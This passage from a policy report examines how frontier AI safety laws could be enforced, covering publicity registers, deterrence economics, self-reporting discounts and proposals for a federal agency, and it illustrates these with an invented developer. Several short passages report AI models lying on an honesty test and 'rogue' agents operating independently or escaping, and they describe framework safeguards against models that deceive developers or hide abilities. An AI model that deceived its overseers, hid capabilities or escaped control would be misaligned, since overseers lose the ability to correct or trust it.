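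Business customers sometimes reacted as well. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its safety violations, according to the Sanford School. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him that their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but customers had not seen the results.

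Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported three effects:

- Hygiene scores rose by about 5%.
- Customers began to respond to hygiene. A restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue before, but an A now brought in about 5% more than a B.
- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

The fall in admissions meant that the kitchens had probably become cleaner. Higher scores alone would not have shown this, because inspectors might have become more generous once their scores affected a restaurant's income.

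That finding has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used hospital data covering a much longer period. It found that Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades began, and that admissions were already falling. When the researchers applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

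In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but accepted that the decline in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from that in the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. The decline appeared across ten counties within the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most of the 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. The main source of the outbreak seems to have been a single egg ranch, and farms had since improved their safety measures.

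The critics have the better argument about illness. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners responded to the grades still stands. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, but without the illness result it is harder to tell whether kitchens became cleaner or inspectors became more lenient.

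Later evidence from New York City is more favourable. In the five years after the city introduced restaurant grades, its salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). This also compares places that may have differed in other ways, so it is not conclusive.

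### Whether AI has the same audiences

Diners who avoid a badly graded restaurant protect themselves. A company that buys a coding model gains much less protection from choosing a developer that carefully tests whether its models can help people make biological weapons, because most of the potential victims are outside the company. Buyers will probably react more strongly to failures that threaten them directly, such as an agent that leaks their data.

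Large business customers may be more responsive. A bank has its own regulators and reputation to consider, and it could drop a developer as Starbucks dropped its supplier. But it would have only a few other frontier developers to choose from, and moving its software to another model would take work.

Investors could even push a developer towards more breaches. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's argument that the people funding huge training runs won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. An investor might be pleased to learn that Larkfield had skipped a test and released its model early. The investor would worry about publicity mainly if it made lawsuits, lost customers or a forced withdrawal more likely.

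Employees are probably the closest match to the audience in Johnson's study. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can find work at a rival, so they have bargaining power even without a union. Some joined their companies because of the safety promises. But many own shares, which gives them a reason to play down a breach.

The figure of 210 inspections cannot carry over to AI, because the press releases Johnson studied reached many workplaces that had little other contact with OSHA. A notice about Larkfield would reach only a handful of other frontier developers, which already follow one another's news. The notice could still show them which duties the authority takes seriously.

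### What AI laws publish

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack. The report goes to the legislature, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Incident reports, employees' reports and companies' assessments of risks from internal use are exempt from public records requests.

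The yearly report covers incidents, so a compliance failure such as Larkfield's skipped test would not appear in it. It may also omit the attack on Hugging Face, which the office judged to be below the reporting threshold. California names a developer when it sues, as it did with OpenAI in November, but it has no official list of lesser breaches. More will become public in Illinois from 2028, when developers must publish summaries of their audits.

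The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but its rules on these models do not expressly require the Commission to publish decisions against developers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the Commission to publish its decisions against companies, including their names and any penalties. The Commission would probably announce a large fine under the AI Act anyway, but it might not disclose that a developer had privately agreed to fix a problem.

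Japan relies much more on reputation. Its 2025 law on promoting AI has no fines. The government can investigate misuse of AI that has harmed people's rights, then advise the companies involved and give information to the public. Press accounts of the bill said this could include naming companies in serious cases. Naming would then be the main penalty, so the law would do little to deter a company that did not care about its reputation in Japan.

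California will leave developers' names out of its report, which weakens most of the benefits of publicity. Suppose the report said that one developer had lost control of an agent for three days. Customers could not avoid that developer, and they might wrongly suspect its rivals. Researchers could not compare the event with what the company had promised in its framework. Legislators could count incidents but could not tell whether the same company was responsible for all of them.

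Other developers could still learn from an anonymous report, as airlines do from NASA's, but only if it explained what went wrong. Aggregation may remove that explanation too, and officials will be tempted to leave out any detail that could identify the company.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can sometimes find a possible breach by comparing a developer's documents. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this in February 2026 after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex.

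OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI rated the new model "High" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. The Midas Project argued that the rating triggered a promise in the framework to protect against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group could not find evidence that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before release. If OpenAI had not done so, it might have broken its own framework and therefore SB 53.

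OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, though it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

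Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, considered the original wording clear. He also argued that, even under its own reading, OpenAI should have assumed the model had high autonomy until it could rule that out. This seems a strong point, because OpenAI had taken that approach to cybersecurity. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company was treating the model as High without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold.

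OpenAI can reply that a company knows best what it meant by its own policy. A judge might give that argument little weight, because the public could see only the policy's wording. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but no court has yet decided whether to treat a safety framework the same way.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation of OpenAI and has not announced a finding. Without a finding, other developers don't learn what counts as a violation if OpenAI broke the law, and OpenAI isn't cleared of the accusation if it did not.

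The dispute returned after the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models reportedly operated independently for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the Midas Project's founder asked where the safeguards were now that a model had clearly shown long-range autonomy. Other experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this and said it was reviewing the incident. The threshold was again open to dispute because its wording refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels".

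xAI made a promise that was easier to check. In August 2025, it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher, whose article for the Midas Project also covers the OpenAI case. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, also concluded that the release violated the policy. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force.

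Google's commitment was vaguer. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. In February, an updated version of its "Deep Think" mode more than doubled an earlier Gemini model's score on a reasoning test. Google told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done more safety tests. Gallagher found this response unsatisfactory. An outsider could not establish what Google had tested, but an authority could do so by demanding the records.

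### Scorecards of developers

Several groups rate developers or keep public lists of their broken promises. The Midas Project's dashboard, Watchtower, tracks alleged violations and changes to safety policies. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asks a panel of experts to give companies letter grades. Its December 2025 index graded eight companies on 35 indicators, and none scored above a C+. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by a Stanford team, scores how much companies disclose.

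Scorecards make long documents easier to compare, and a company may copy a rival's better practice to improve its grade. But the grades are based mostly on published documents and companies' own answers, so a developer whose staff ignore its strict framework could outscore one with modest promises and careful staff. Restaurant grades in Los Angeles were based on about 75,000 inspections in 2003 alone, according to the Transparency Policy Project, whereas AI scorecards have no comparable evidence behind them.

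The grades also depend on judgements about which reasonable people could disagree, such as how much a whistleblower policy should count compared with a test for biological risks. Readers can't see these choices in a single letter grade. If the questions change between editions, a company's score may fall even if the company hasn't got worse.

Companies may also aim for the score itself. After the dispute over MASK, xAI released another model that scored 49%, just inside its limit, according to Gallagher. The improvement may have been real, but a score so close to the limit is weak evidence that the model is honest in ordinary use.

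A scorecard is therefore most useful for deciding what to investigate. Agencies should not base fines on its grades, and customers should not treat a high grade as a safety certificate.

### What a public register could contain

An official register would record what an authority had found and whether the developer had fixed it. OSHA already publishes inspection records online, including cases that are still open. In an AI register, an entry for Larkfield, with invented dates, might look like this:

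| Field | Larkfield's entry | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and date found | Case 14; 20 May | On the day of the finding |
| Developer and model | Larkfield; version 7 | After Larkfield has had a chance to reply |
| Duty breached | Following its own framework: network break-in test before release | With the name |
| How the authority found it | Withheld to protect a source | Only if nobody could be identified from it |
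| Developer's response | "This was an update, not a new model" | With the name |
| Correction | Run the full test by 30 June | With the name |
| Technical details | Weakness found during the late test | After the repair, or after 90 days unless the authority gives a reason for more time |
| Status | Contested, then corrected | At each change |
| Who checked the correction | Inspectors, who reran part of the test on 10 July | When they finish |
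| Date closed | 15 July | On closure |

The register should identify the duty breached precisely enough for a reader to find the relevant sentence in the law or the framework. The status should distinguish an accusation from a proven breach, and the register should keep cases that ended with no breach found. An entry recording that no breach was found could have cleared OpenAI's name in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, if the attorney general had investigated and agreed with the company.

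**Naming companies before appeals end.** Publicity can hurt a company that later turns out to be innocent, and a correction may attract less attention than the accusation. But waiting for every appeal to finish could take years and weaken the warning to other firms. OSHA often publicized penalties very quickly. In one case described in a 2017 draft of Johnson's study, an inspector issued $73,275 in penalties to a poultry plant in Georgia, and the local newspaper reported OSHA's press release the same day. The evidence for publicity therefore comes largely from cases in which OSHA named employers before they had much chance to contest its findings.

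A short delay would be a reasonable compromise. The authority could name Larkfield after considering its reply, mark the case as contested, and publish the company's response beside the finding. In Europe, publication could happen when the Commission adopts a decision. California has no equivalent administrative decision, so the attorney general could add a case when filing a lawsuit or reaching a settlement.

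Publishing a compliance failure can expose a security flaw. A notice that Larkfield's monitoring does not cover some of its servers, for example, would help attackers as well as customers. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software, faces the same problem and normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A register could likewise name the duty that was breached and the deadline for correcting the failure, while temporarily withholding details of the weakness. Some information, such as a way to get a model to help with a biological weapon, should never be published. But many compliance failures, such as a missing report or a skipped test, reveal nothing an attacker could use, so security would be a poor reason to withhold them.

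The problem of discouraging self-reports is harder to solve. OpenAI's own note about its ambiguous wording gave critics some of their best material, and Mowshowitz points out that punishing the company would partly punish it for making good commitments and admitting it had not met them. Publicity would give lawyers another reason to advise developers to admit as little as possible.

The authority could reward a developer for reporting its own breach by publishing the entry without the company's name for six months, and leaving the name out permanently if the breach harmed nobody and the company fixed it on time. If an inspector or employee uncovered the breach first, the authority would publish the name as usual, so Larkfield would have a reason to report the missing test before somebody else did. Anonymity would weaken the deterrent for first breaches. The authority should therefore refuse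 it for repeated breaches and serious incidents, which developers have a legal duty to report anyway.

Officials could also use delay and redaction to hide embarrassing cases, so the case number and date should appear on the day of the finding, even if every other field is blank. Readers could then count the entries still missing a name or a correction, and ask the authority why a case from May was still blank in December.

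## How large penalties must be to deter

Bad publicity may cost a developer less than it gains by breaking the law, and penalties then have to make up the difference. Economists usually work out how large those penalties must be with a method from Gary Becker (1968). *Crime and Punishment* assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Becker applied this to every kind of violation, from murder to traffic offences.

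For a company that cares only about its average result, a fine deters a breach only if **pF > G**:

- **G** is what the company gains from the breach.
- **F** is the fine it pays if the authority proves the breach.
- **p** is the probability that the authority does so, between 0 and 1.

A company that commits the breach ends up with G − F if the authority punishes it and with G if not. Its average gain is G − pF, so it loses on average only when the expected penalty, pF, is larger than G.

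Suppose Larkfield gains $50 million by skipping its break-in test and releasing a model early, and there is a 10% chance that an authority catches and fines it. To deter this, the fine must exceed $500 million. If the law allows at most $1 million, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. Even if Larkfield were certain to be fined, it would keep at least $49 million of the gain.

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so whether it would deter Larkfield from skipping the test depends on the company's size. With a turnover of $10 billion, the largest fine is $300 million and the expected penalty is $30 million, so skipping the test still saves money. Skipping stops saving money when turnover reaches about $16.7 billion. At $20 billion, for example, the expected penalty is $60 million.

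Taking away Larkfield's $50 million profit on top of the fine would help only a little, because the company would lose the profit only if caught. The fine would still have to exceed $450 million.

### The maximum fines

| Law | Maximum penalty | What determines the amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Severity | Public.Law |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Severity | New York State Senate |
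| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as New York | Severity | Illinois General Assembly |
| New York and Illinois, missing or false disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | Number of days | New York State Senate; Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the developer has made | *Article 101* |

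New York's maximum penalties were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster, before the amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that when Illinois's governor signed SB 315, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion. A fine of 3% of that would be about $2 billion, while a fine of $1 million would equal about eight minutes of revenue. The $2 billion fine would outweigh a $50 million gain even if the chance of punishment were only 2.5%.

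This is an illustration, because the law bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. If the European Commission counts back from the date of its decision, as it does in competition cases, a fine imposed in December 2026 would depend on revenue in 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate over a full year, the maximum fine would be about $170 million, and with a 10% chance of punishment the expected penalty would be $17 million, too little to deter Larkfield's breach. From 1 January 2027, the maximum could be several times higher, because it would depend on 2026 revenue. While a company is growing this fast, the EU's penalty is much weaker than the percentage suggests.

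### What counts as one violation

The state maximums apply to each violation, but the penalty clauses give no method for counting violations. Larkfield skipped one test and published one false report, which looks like two violations. It would owe at most $2 million in California. New York and Illinois could each charge $4 million if their courts treated the false report as a later violation. From 2028, when Illinois's framework duty applies, the three states together could collect $10 million, which is a fiftieth of the fine needed.

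A court might instead count each day that the untested model stayed on sale. After 100 days, the maximum would be $100 million in California and $298 million in New York. Courts have sometimes counted large numbers of violations under other laws. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each brochure or other marketing message about pelvic mesh implants that was counted as a violation. But skipping a test once is less obviously a repeated act than sending out thousands of brochures, so a developer would have a good argument for the lower count.

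Counting each document once can even make lying cheaper than reporting honestly. Suppose that an honest report would reveal the missing test and give California a 50% chance of punishing Larkfield. The expected penalty would be $500,000. A false report adds a second violation, which raises the total penalty to $2 million, but if it cuts the chance of punishment to 10%, the expected penalty falls to $200,000. The extra penalty for the lie would have to be more than $4 million to remove this advantage.

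A daily penalty works best once an authority has found a breach, because the company can no longer hope to escape notice. If Larkfield earns $1 million a day from the untested model, a daily penalty slightly above that would make it stop, provided the penalty was certain to be imposed. The $1,000 daily penalty in New York and Illinois, which Anthropic earns in about half a second, is far too low to have this effect and applies only to the disclosure statement. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no separate rate for them.

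### When punishment is unlikely

Fines cost the state little, while catching offenders requires staff. Economists have therefore argued that a government can save money by raising the fine and investigating less often, as long as pF stays the same. For a $50 million gain, the trade looks like this:

| Chance of punishment | Fine needed | Share of $68 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | 0.15% |
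| 10% | $500 million | 0.7% |
| 1% | $5 billion | 7% |
| 0.1% | $50 billion | 74% |

The EU's maximum fine is large enough to deter in the top two rows but not in the others. The fine needed in the last row might bankrupt the company, and few judges would impose it for a skipped test.

It is probably better to raise the chance of punishment. A 10% chance might be the product of a 50% chance that somebody reports the missing test, a 50% chance that the authority then obtains the evidence, and a 40% chance that it wins the case. If whistleblower protection, record-keeping rules and clearer promises raised each of these to 80%, the overall chance would rise to 51% and the fine needed would fall below $100 million. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why.

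Mistakes by investigators also weaken deterrence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that this happens both when they clear guilty companies, which makes breaking the law safer, and when they punish innocent ones, which makes obeying it less worthwhile. Suppose investigators clear 20% of the guilty companies they examine and wrongly condemn 10% of the innocent ones. An expected penalty of $60 million then deters only as much as one of $42 million would if investigators made no mistakes. This is a serious problem for vague duties such as "appropriate" testing.

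### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell's main result concerns companies that confess. Suppose a developer that breaks the law faces a 10% chance of a $600 million fine (F), so its expected penalty is $60 million. Suppose also that the authority offers a reduced penalty (r) of $59 million to any developer that reports its own breach before an investigation.

1. A developer that has already broken the law compares r with pF. It reports, because a certain $59 million is slightly better than an average loss of $60 million.
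2. A developer deciding whether to break the law knows it can later take the cheaper option. A breach will therefore cost it $59 million instead of $60 million, so the offer barely changes the decision. Larkfield, with $50 million to gain, still obeys.
3. The authority no longer has to investigate the developers that reported. It keeps the same 10% chance of investigating the rest.

If the authority investigates a tenth of 100 companies at $1 million each, it spends $10 million. If 20 of the companies are offenders and they all report, it investigates a tenth of the remaining 80 and spends $8 million. The saving would be small with only five or six frontier developers. An early report is more valuable because officials can have the test run before the AI model does any damage, a benefit that Kaplow and Shavell's basic model leaves out.

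A penalty of $59 million is about 90% below the full fine, but its leniency should be judged against the expected penalty. If the authority waived the penalty entirely, Larkfield could release its AI model early, confess the next day and keep the whole $50 million. The authority also cannot relax its checks on companies that report nothing. In a more general version of the model with several kinds of offence, these are the companies it should investigate most often.

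The scheme fails when p is very small. Under California's $1 million maximum, a 10% chance of punishment caps r at $100,000, and a 0.1% chance caps it at $1,000. A confession would cost far more than that in lawyers' fees and lost customers. Even with a $600 million fine, a 1% chance of punishment makes the expected penalty only $6 million. If confessing costs a developer $5 million in other ways, the authority can charge it only about $1 million more before silence becomes cheaper. A discount therefore works only alongside a real chance of discovery, and none of the penalty clauses in the four laws sets that chance.

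### Watching past offenders more closely

*Regulatory dealing* describes how American polluters complied with the law a significant part of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance. This is puzzling because Becker's condition seems to predict that companies will routinely ignore laws with weak penalties.

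Winston Harrington, an economist, suggested an explanation in 1988. If a regulator inspects past offenders more often and fines them more, companies will obey partly to get off the list. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this on 114 students, who chose whether to comply while moving between two groups:

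| | Ordinary group | Closely watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| How a player leaves | Inspectors find a violation | Inspectors find compliance, followed by a 90% chance of release |

In one version of the game, complying cost 200 a round. The expected fine in the closely watched group was only 150, so a player thinking one round ahead would violate. But a player who always violated would stay in that group and pay an average of 1,500 over the expected length of the game. A player who complied until released, then violated until caught again, would pay about 877. The prospect of release therefore gave players a reason to comply even though the expected fine was lower than the cost of complying.

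The students behaved roughly as Harrington predicted, though less sharply. In the version closest to his theory, they complied 63% of the time in the closely watched group and 11% in the ordinary one. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of inspections in a real industry, Canadian petroleum storage, which found that they deterred later violations, but only slightly. Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that Harrington's result may not hold if the regulator doesn't know each firm's compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

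An AI regulator could apply Harrington's method by checking every release from a developer that had skipped a test, perhaps for a year, and only a sample of other developers' releases. The delay from these checks could cost the developer far more than $1 million. New York and Illinois raise the fine for later violations, but their penalty clauses leave out the other half of Harrington's method, which is raising the chance of discovering a violation.

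Under this method, companies with moderate compliance costs break the rules until an inspector catches them. That may be acceptable for late reports, but it would be reckless to allow it for tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A regulator should therefore check those tests at every developer, whatever its record.

### From persuasion to withdrawal from the market

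*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes that regulators use a pyramid of sanctions with persuasion at the base. A regulator starts there, escalates only if a company resists, and moves back down if the company begins to cooperate. Most cases should end near the base, because companies know that continued resistance would bring harsher sanctions.

| Ayres and Braithwaite's example | EU rules on AI models | California's SB 53 |
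|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Technical compliance dialogue | No formal step |
| Warning letter | Request for information or correction | No formal step |
| Civil fine | Up to 3% of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Criminal prosecution | None | None |
| Temporary shutdown | Restriction of the model, or an urgent interim ban | None |
| Permanent loss of licence | Withdrawal or recall of the model | None |

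The European Commission can use most of the increasingly severe enforcement measures, while California can impose only a small fine unless its attorney general obtains a court order under another law.

Starting gently helps a regulator learn about problems. Braithwaite watched inspections of coal mines and nursing homes in which managers took the inspector aside, pointed out a danger that head office wouldn't pay to fix, and asked the inspector to insist. Larkfield's specialists might do the same if their bosses had cancelled the break-in test. They would have less reason to confide in an official who could never force the company to act.

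The ladder also makes delay expensive. If the fine is the same after a year of negotiation as after a week, a company has an incentive to negotiate for a year. An AI developer might sell two more generations of the model in that time.

*Certainty of Punishment* cites research in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement reduced compliance with environmental rules. It also cites evidence that financial incentives, particularly small ones, can crowd out people's wish to do the right thing. If AI engineers react the same way, a $1 million penalty could do some harm, because executives might start to treat it as the price of skipping a test.

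A regulator whose only strong sanction is drastic is in a weak position. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences. Recalling a leading AI model would raise the same difficulty, since hospitals, banks and government offices might depend on the model. Suppose a recall would cost Larkfield $5 billion, but the company sees only a 1% chance that officials would order one after proving a breach. The expected cost is then $50 million. A three-month ban on new releases might cost $1 billion, and if Larkfield sees a 40% chance of that, the expected cost is $400 million. The milder sanction deters eight times as much because Larkfield thinks officials are far more likely to impose it.

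Regulators therefore need several steps between a fine and a recall. They could stop a developer from taking new customers for a model, cut off the model's internet access, or block the next version until the developer finishes the missing test. They should also be able to skip steps when a model may already be dangerous, because a month spent sending letters could be too long.

### Harm too large for any fine

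Deterrence by fines assumes that the offender can pay. In their basic model, Kaplow and Shavell assume that the largest possible fine, which they suggest thinking of as the offender's wealth, is at least as great as the harm. This could be false in a catastrophe. If a model caused $1 trillion of damage, a developer worth $100 billion could pay at most a tenth of that, and the money would not reverse any deaths.

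The gain from a violation may also be too large for a fine to deter it. If executives believe that building the most powerful AI first is worth $100 billion to the company, and the chance of punishment is 10%, the fine would have to be at least $1 trillion. Executives who expect to either win everything or go out of business may not consider fines at all.

Both problems favour acting before harm occurs. A fine after a disaster serves mainly as a warning to the companies still competing. An authority can instead punish a skipped test while the company still has money and no damage has been done or, better still, keep the model off the market until the test is done.

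None of this justifies the largest possible fine for every breach. Becker asked how many offences a society should tolerate, because preventing all of them would cost more than it saved. A fine of $500 million for a report filed two days late would drive away smaller developers and prevent little harm. If a skipped biological weapons test carried the same fine, a developer in trouble would also have no financial reason to choose the late report over the skipped test. A sensible schedule would therefore set low fines for paperwork breaches and a very high maximum for skipped safety tests and deliberate lies.

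### Penalties for executives

Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the person who cancelled a safety test may already have collected a bonus. The penalty clauses in the three state laws and Article 101 apply to developers, not to the people who run them.

Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, noted that employees and officers had become more common targets for environmental penalties in the United States. In competition law, according to the economist Joseph Harrington's *Comment on Antitrust Sanctions* (2010), Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright argued that governments can't raise corporate fines enough to deter price-fixing and should rely more on penalties for individuals, especially bans on holding senior jobs.

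Banning executives from the industry may deter them when a fine cannot. If a Larkfield executive earns a $5 million bonus for releasing a model on time, and the chance of punishment is 10%, a personal fine would have to exceed $50 million to be a deterrent. Few executives could pay that, and the company might reimburse those who could. Nobody can serve a ban for someone else, and several years out of the industry could cost a senior AI executive tens of millions of dollars in pay.

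Personal liability also has drawbacks. Cautious executives may avoid writing anything down, which leaves investigators with less evidence. Companies may blame a junior engineer who had no power to delay the release. Good candidates may refuse to run a safety team if they could be punished for a danger that nobody understood at the time.

Punishing individuals can also undermine self-reporting. A confession might save Larkfield hundreds of millions of dollars, but the executives who decide whether to confess could lose their careers. Angelucci and Han observe that schemes for companies that confess often also protect the employees involved, while schemes for employees who come forward are rare. Protecting everyone would leave the person who cancelled the test unpunished, so the law could limit protection to staff who promptly help uncover the breach.

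Personal liability for executives has the fewest drawbacks when the duty is narrow and the executive can easily tell whether they have met it. After the Enron scandal, Congress required the chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports and made it a crime to knowingly certify a false one. An AI law could similarly require a named executive to sign a statement, before each release, that the company had completed every test in its framework. Larkfield's executive would be liable for knowingly signing a false statement about whether the specialists had tested the model, but not for failing to predict what it might do.

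## Whether AI needs a new enforcement agency

A ban on releasing the next model might deter a frontier developer better than any fine, but the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois give nobody the power to impose such a ban. Some authority would need that power, and staff who know when to use it. Legislators disagree about whether to strengthen an existing agency or create a new one.

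### The options

A government can organise enforcement in five main ways:

- **Existing agencies with existing powers.** The FTC, state attorneys general and the regulators of particular industries apply the laws they already have. Most American enforcement works like this today.
- **Existing agencies with new powers.** Legislators give an established department authority over frontier models, as New York did with its Department of Financial Services.
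- **A coordinating body.** Officials from several agencies share information and agree on who handles a case, but the body cannot fine anyone. The White House's AI task force is close to this.
- **A new regulator.** A public body with its own staff, budget and legal powers supervises AI developers as its main job.
- **An industry-funded self-regulator.** Developers pay for a private body that sets and applies standards, and a government agency supervises it.

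Suppose an employee warns officials that Larkfield, the invented developer, will release a model next week without the break-in test it promised. A coordinating body could spread the warning quickly but could not stop the release. An established department, a new regulator or a supervised self-regulator could each stop it, but only if a law gave it that power. So the wording of the law matters at least as much as the choice of body.

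### Proposals from 2017 to 2026

In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms", an agency that would approve some algorithms before anyone could sell them, as the FDA does with medicines. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, quotes his reasoning that complex drugs resemble "black-box algorithms". A drug company can show in trials that a medicine works without fully understanding why.

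In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked US senators for a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits.

In 2024 five senators from both parties introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office within the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed giving the oversight role to the Energy Department instead. Under their bill, developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models for government testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight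 into frontier AI*.

The proposals multiplied in 2026:

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Main powers | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Mandatory testing; fines of at least $1 million a day | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 | LegisLetter |
| Watchdog modelled on FINRA | An industry-funded body reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Safety reviews of models; details undecided | Under White House review in July | Claims Journal |
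| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Federal government, with a new AI Risk Board | Mandatory testing before release | Announced in July; not law | Axios |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | An under secretary of commerce | Registration, yearly private audits, incident reports | Published in July; not law | Office of Representative Lori Trahan |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A Cabinet-level Department of AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence; policing of the industry | Introduced in September; not law | Barrett |
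| AI Safety Board bill (Warner and Schatz) | A board within the Commerce Department | Binding standards; access to models 45 days before release | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September | Roll Call |

Details of the Hawley bill come from LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) covers Warner's July bill, and *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Lori Trahan's office, describes her bill. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes the most drastic proposal. The proposal's House sponsor, Greg Casar, said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's November article on the bill.

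The AI Safety Board bill failed on the Senate floor on 29 September. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass it, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Any one senator can block this shortcut, so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits.

The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, twice as long as California allows, or within 72 hours if national security were in imminent danger. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, argued that companies approaching enormous stock market listings would not put safety ahead of profit. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that he also said agents were already escaping and causing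 real harm.

Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wants federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and is working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Senators in both parties are therefore considering strong federal powers, but they disagree about who should hold them and what should happen to state laws.

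### What existing powers have produced

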